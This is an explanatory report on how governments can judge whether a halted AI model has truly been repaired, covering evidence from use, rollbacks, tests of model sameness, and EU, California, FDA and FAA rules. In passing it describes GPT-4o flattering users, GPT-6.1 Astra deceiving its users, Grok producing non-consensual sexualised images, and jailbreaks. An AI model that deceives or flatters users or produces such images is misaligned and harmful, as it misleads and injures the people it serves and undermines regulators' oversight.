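In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. All three had restored access by early February, after receiving assurances about new safeguards.

Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain tested Grok that January, after the company had announced new restrictions, using photographs of themselves and their colleagues. Grok still often produced such images, even when they told it that the person hadn't agreed. The restrictions could differ between countries, so this isn't direct evidence of what users in Indonesia or Malaysia could do. A government that relies on a company's assurances should run the same test from inside the country before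 it lifts a block, and repeat it a few weeks later.

### How far to trust a record of use

Putting a repaired model back into use can show that the repair failed much sooner than it can show that it worked. A handful of violations in Austin showed that Waymo's cars still passed school buses, but showing that a serious failure has become very rare may take years, given how many miles automated cars must drive to prove they are safe. An official who allows a model to return can therefore treat a recurrence as strong evidence that the repair failed, but should be cautious about treating a month without one as evidence that it worked.

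The time needed to show that a repair worked depends on how often the failure used to happen. Suppose an agent deleted somebody's files about once a month before its developer repaired it. By the rule of three, about three months without a deletion would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure had become rarer. But if the developer releases a new version every two weeks, no version will be in use for three months. The record then supports the repair only if none of the later updates affected the failure. The Waymo case began with an update that nobody expected to affect school buses.

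Months without reported failures may also mean that nobody is reporting them. NHTSA opened its first school bus inquiry after a media report of one incident in Atlanta. It reasoned that there had probably been others because the cars were covering two million miles a week, and it was right. Austin could count the incidents because its buses had cameras, but most chatbot conversations have no outside observer. Users who get help with a cyberattack won't report it, and those told a confident lie may never find out. For failures like these, the developer's logs are often the only record, so an outside reviewer needs access to them and some way to check that they're complete.

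A developer could create a comparison group by giving the repaired version to a random half of its users and keeping the rest on the old one. This would avoid the difficulty with careful Tesla owners, because chance would decide who got the repair. It's a good idea for a minor fault, such as a chatbot that makes its answers too long, but when taxis are driving past school buses, a company should not leave half of them unrepaired to get better statistics. Waymo installed its correction in stages over 12 days, which was appropriately quick but too short to learn much from comparing the two groups. When the failure is dangerous, the comparison has to come from tests of the old version away from the public.

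### Rolling back and patching

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o failure by restoring an earlier version, while Waymo and Tesla patched their software. The earlier version already had a record of use, which is evidence that newly patched software lacks. People had used it without the same complaints, so OpenAI could restore it without first understanding exactly why the update had gone wrong.

A rollback works only if the failure is new. Tesla couldn't have fixed Autopilot by restoring an older version, because NHTSA found the same pattern of crashes across all models and hardware versions. Waymo might have been able to go back, since it traced its fault to the August release. That would probably have removed the fault, but also any improvements in the release, perhaps including corrections to other dangerous behaviour. Waymo's patch avoided this loss, but the company released it with other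 changes to how the cars behaved around school buses, so it put several untried changes on the road at once.

The old version's record also has to be relevant. A driving system withdrawn in July, when most schools are closed, may have met few school buses in its last weeks. For jailbreaks, an old record can be misleading, because attackers may since have published methods that work on the old version. The developer must also restore everything else that affected the old model's behaviour, because old weights combined with new instructions or a new filter form a system that nobody has used before. OpenAI, for example, first tried to reduce the flattery by changing GPT-4o's system prompt before it replaced the model.

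Even a good rollback is only a temporary fix if the developer still wants what the update was meant to provide. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates by May 2025, according to Willison, and OpenAI was always going to make another. The next version needs its own tests, including the one that was missing last time. A newly released model may have no earlier version to return to. Claude Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the US government acted, so Anthropic patched it.

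A developer with no good earlier version to restore can restrict what the system does until a patch is ready. Waymo did this in 2026 after it found that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA records that the company limited freeway driving across the 3,871 affected cars while it developed new software. Keeping a car off the freeway prevents this failure without relying on an untested repair. But it also produces no evidence about the repair, which can begin to build a track record only when the cars return to the freeway.

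## Whether a retrained model counts as the same system

When a developer retrains a halted model, someone has to decide whether the halt still applies. If the retrained model counts as the same system, the halt still applies, but favourable test results from before the retraining may also count. If it counts as a new system, the halt may lapse, in which case the earlier results no longer count either.

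Developers have an incentive to call a retrained model new when the halt is in dispute, and to call it the same system when somebody asks for a full set of new tests. A government that wants to keep the model off the market can call it the same system to keep the halt in force, or a new one to require the full set of tests.

Such claims can be consistent. A good repair changes the behaviour that caused the halt and leaves the rest alone, so most of the old test results might still hold. But the developer has to show which behaviours changed and which didn't, and calling the whole model "new" or "the same" doesn't show that.

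### Four tests of sameness

The strictest test is whether the weights are identical. A developer can check this with SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function that turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code, so if the codes match, the files are the same.

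Models with different codes may still be almost the same, because one step of retraining changes the code, and so does saving the same weights in another file format. A match doesn't cover the filter, instructions and settings, so a regulator would need a separate code for each. An outsider who sees only the chatbot has to trust that the servers run the files the developer checked.

A looser test is common origin, under which two models are the same if the developer trained both from one base model. This test suits a halt when the fault may lie in the base model, because every model trained from that base could have inherited it. But even a thoroughly repaired model would still count as the halted one. Origin can also be hard to define, because developers sometimes merge the weights of two models, or distil an old model into a new one that shares none of its weights.

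Officials mostly care about behaviour, so they could ask whether the two versions behave the same within a stated tolerance. Someone has to choose which behaviours to compare and the tolerance, such as a difference of at most one percentage point in the rate of harmful answers. A small test can find no difference even when a large one exists, so testers need enough data to rule out a difference bigger than the tolerance. If both versions fail about 5 per cent of the time, ruling out a difference of one point takes at least 2,600 runs of each version at the usual level of confidence.

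The last test is whether the product has the same name and purpose. A developer could easily escape a halt that depended on the name by renaming the model. Purpose matters more, because the same weights may be acceptable for summarising meetings but not for choosing whom to hire. European law treats a change of purpose as a reason for a new assessment.

### Comparing two services from the outside

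People who can't see the weights can still compare the text two services produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*, partly to catch companies that advertise a well-known open model but run an altered version. The tester sends the same prompts to both services many times. If both run the same model, replies from different services should be as similar to each other as replies from the same service.

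To measure resemblance, the test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). It then calculates:

difference = average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B

Suppose two replies from the same service match in 12 positions on average. If replies from different services also match in 12, the difference is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether chance could explain a difference of 6, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two services at random, recalculate the difference, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a difference of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the services differ.

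With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77 per cent of the time. (A watermark is a hidden pattern that marks text as a particular service's.) It detected every swap between models from different families, but only 75 per cent of swaps between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. The researchers found that 11 of the 31 commercial Llama services they checked in summer 2024 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

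The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps on 1,000 examples. It did so even when the examples were code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. A developer who retrains a model on one subject therefore can't assume that old test results on other subjects still hold.

For a halted model, the test is more useful for prompting further checks than for reaching a conclusion. It detects 77 per cent of altered models, so a pass is weak evidence that nothing changed. A detected difference may be harmless, such as a new habit of phrasing. The result also depends on the prompts. If they are Wikipedia passages, the test would miss a new filter against cyberattacks, because the filter would not affect the replies. The tester also needs replies from the halted version, which is another reason to keep a copy of it.

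### Fable 5 and the successors to GPT-6.1 Astra

The four tests give different answers for the models halted in 2026:

| Test | Fable 5 before and after its halt | GPT-6.1 Astra and a successor trained from its base |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Apparently yes | No |
| Common origin | Yes | Yes |
| Same behaviour | Apparently not on some coding tasks | Should differ, if the retraining works |
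| Same name and purpose | Yes | Similar purpose, different version number |

The journalist Lacsina reports in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the underlying model "hasn't fundamentally changed" and that the difference is in the layer around it. That fits Anthropic's account of a new classifier, but the company has not published a hash that would let anyone confirm it.

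Some users disagreed. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* quotes BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, as saying "This is not the model that got banned." BridgeMind reported that Fable 5's scores had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 for debugging and from 73.6 to 38.4 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). It blamed the new safeguards for passing too many tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the scores, and the drop is surprisingly large given that Opus 4.8 is a capable model.

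Both descriptions can be right, because Lacsina is describing the weights and BridgeMind is describing the product. If the weights are unchanged, earlier tests of the model without its filters are still valid. Tests of the finished product need repeating, because a different model, Opus 4.8, now answers some requests. If Anthropic changes Opus 4.8, the product's behaviour can change again while Fable 5 stays the same.

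OpenAI plans to train future versions of GPT-6 from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra. Because OpenAI cancelled Astra's release itself, it can decide whether the cancellation covers those versions. If a government had ordered the halt, an order tied to the exact weights would stop applying after one more training step, even if the model still deceived its users. An order covering every model trained from the base would cover successors whether or not they inherited the fault. Since OpenAI hasn't published evidence of where the deception came from, a government would have reason to choose the broader order and let OpenAI show that a particular successor is free of the fault.

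### Substantial modification in European law

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system modified in this way counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

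Some of the old evidence still applies to a system that is new in this sense. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, a provider needn't repeat tests of anything the modification leaves unaffected. This rule is sensible for a machine with separate parts, but it is harder to apply to a retrained model, because training on code, for example, can change how the model writes about everything else.

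It is also unclear whether a repair is a substantial modification. The test in the Blue Guide is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, which a successful repair shouldn't do. The Act's definition depends only on whether the change affects compliance, and Schnurr describes it as neutral about the direction of the effect. Read literally, it would cover retraining that brings a failing system back into compliance. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks, including fine-tuning, unlearning, revised system prompts and reconfigured filters.

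If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance don't count as substantial, so they don't require a reassessment. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment leaves more room for later updates, but a regulator should check that the provider tested the whole range.

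Evidence about a system can also become outdated when someone changes a different system. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If an update makes the first system more accurate, the second may perform worse, because its makers tested it with the old estimates. Nobody has changed the second system, and the update to the first may not count as substantial.

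Amendments agreed in 2026 delayed these rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the requirements for systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

The rules on substantial modification fit a general chatbot poorly because it has no assessed purpose to compare a change with. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind such chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life, so no amount of retraining by the developer makes it a new model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that the threshold based on computing power applies only when somebody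 else modifies the model.

On this reading, GPT-6.1 Astra and any successor that OpenAI trains from its base are one model. The developer therefore can't escape its duties by retraining, but this doesn't make old test results valid for the successor. The developer must keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

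Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, that means more than 10²⁵. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, the company's duties cover only its own modification.

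These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They address who must document a model and manage its risks, but not whether an order halting one version applies to the next.

### California's rule on modified models

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

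The law requires the same report for a new model and a substantially modified one, so a developer gains little by arguing over which of the two a retrained model is. It could avoid the report by arguing that the modification wasn't substantial, and the law doesn't define that term. Instead, each large developer must explain in a public safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The developer must follow its framework, and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change to it. Outsiders can therefore hold a company to its own definition, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

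The law does prevent a developer from presenting a retrained model as a small new one. When calculating whether the model passes the 10²⁶ threshold, the developer must include the original training as well as any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

In September 2026 California added two laws on independent audits. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, they set standards for auditors and a framework for checking whether AI systems comply with state law. These auditors could usefully check whether a developer consistently applies its own definition of "substantially modified".

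### Planned changes to medical devices and new versions of aircraft

US rules for medical devices go further than the AI Act in letting a company plan its changes. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. For AI devices, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

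A halt usually follows a failure that nobody anticipated, so a plan written in advance is unlikely to include the repair. But a developer and a regulator could agree in advance on how to test any repair, including who runs the tests and what score is good enough. This would make it harder for the developer to choose whichever tests its repaired model passed.

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes the design can usually get the certificate amended, and needs a new one only if the change is so extensive that the FAA must re-examine almost the whole aircraft. After a significant change, the affected areas generally have to meet current safety rules, while unaffected areas can often stay under older ones.

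The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of treating a changed system as the same one. The FAA approved it in 2017 by amending a certificate that dates from the 1960s. MCAS, a small software addition to the old design, was involved in both of the crashes that followed. After the crashes, an international panel of aviation authorities recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft. A retrained model needs that kind of review even more, because its developer can rarely rule out that retraining affected a given ability.

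### Computing power as a measure of change

The Commission's threshold is hard to defend as a measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If each of the 1,000 examples in Gao, Liang and Guestrin's fine-tuning experiment had 500 tokens, the fine-tuning used about one 30-millionth of the computing power of the original training. That is a ten-millionth of what the threshold requires, yet their test could often detect the change. Some changes that need little computing power are also dangerous, as the experiments on relearning and insecure code showed.

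Training that uses a lot of computing power can also change very little that matters. For example, a company might teach a model another language without changing how it responds to requests for help with a weapon.

The Commission accepts that computing power is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but says companies need a criterion they can easily check. Developers can estimate the computing power they used fairly simply, while nobody can write a complete list of the abilities a general-purpose model should have. A much lower threshold would also impose a provider's duties on many small firms that fine-tune a model for their own customers.

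That reply is convincing for the Commission's purpose of deciding who has to do the paperwork. It is much less convincing for deciding whether a repaired model can keep its old test results, because a company can test the changed model instead of guessing from the amount of compute used to change it. Regulators could still use a simple trigger, in which any change in the hash of the weights or filter requires a short set of tests, including one for the failure that caused the halt. A result outside the agreed tolerance could then require the full set.

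### Writing orders and approvals that survive a change

A government can avoid much of the argument over whether a retrained model is the same system by stating which versions its order covers. The FAA's door plug order, for example, covered only 737-9s with the plug installed. An order against an AI model could similarly cover any version trained from the same base, including one that has been renamed or briefly retrained, until the developer shows that the version no longer has the fault.

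The systemic-risk rules in the Commission's guidelines offer a useful precedent for approving a halted model's return to service. A developer can persuade the Commission that a very large model doesn't pose a systemic risk. If the facts behind that decision later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again, whether or not the changed model is considered new, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

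The official who approves a halted model's return could list the facts the approval depends on, such as the hash of the weights, the version of the filter and the model that answers blocked requests. If the developer replaces the filter, the official would need new jailbreak tests but could keep earlier results for the model without the filter. If the developer retrains the model, the official would need to recheck most of the favourable results. In either case, the official should keep the record of the original failure, because a fault in the old version is a good reason to look for it in the new one.
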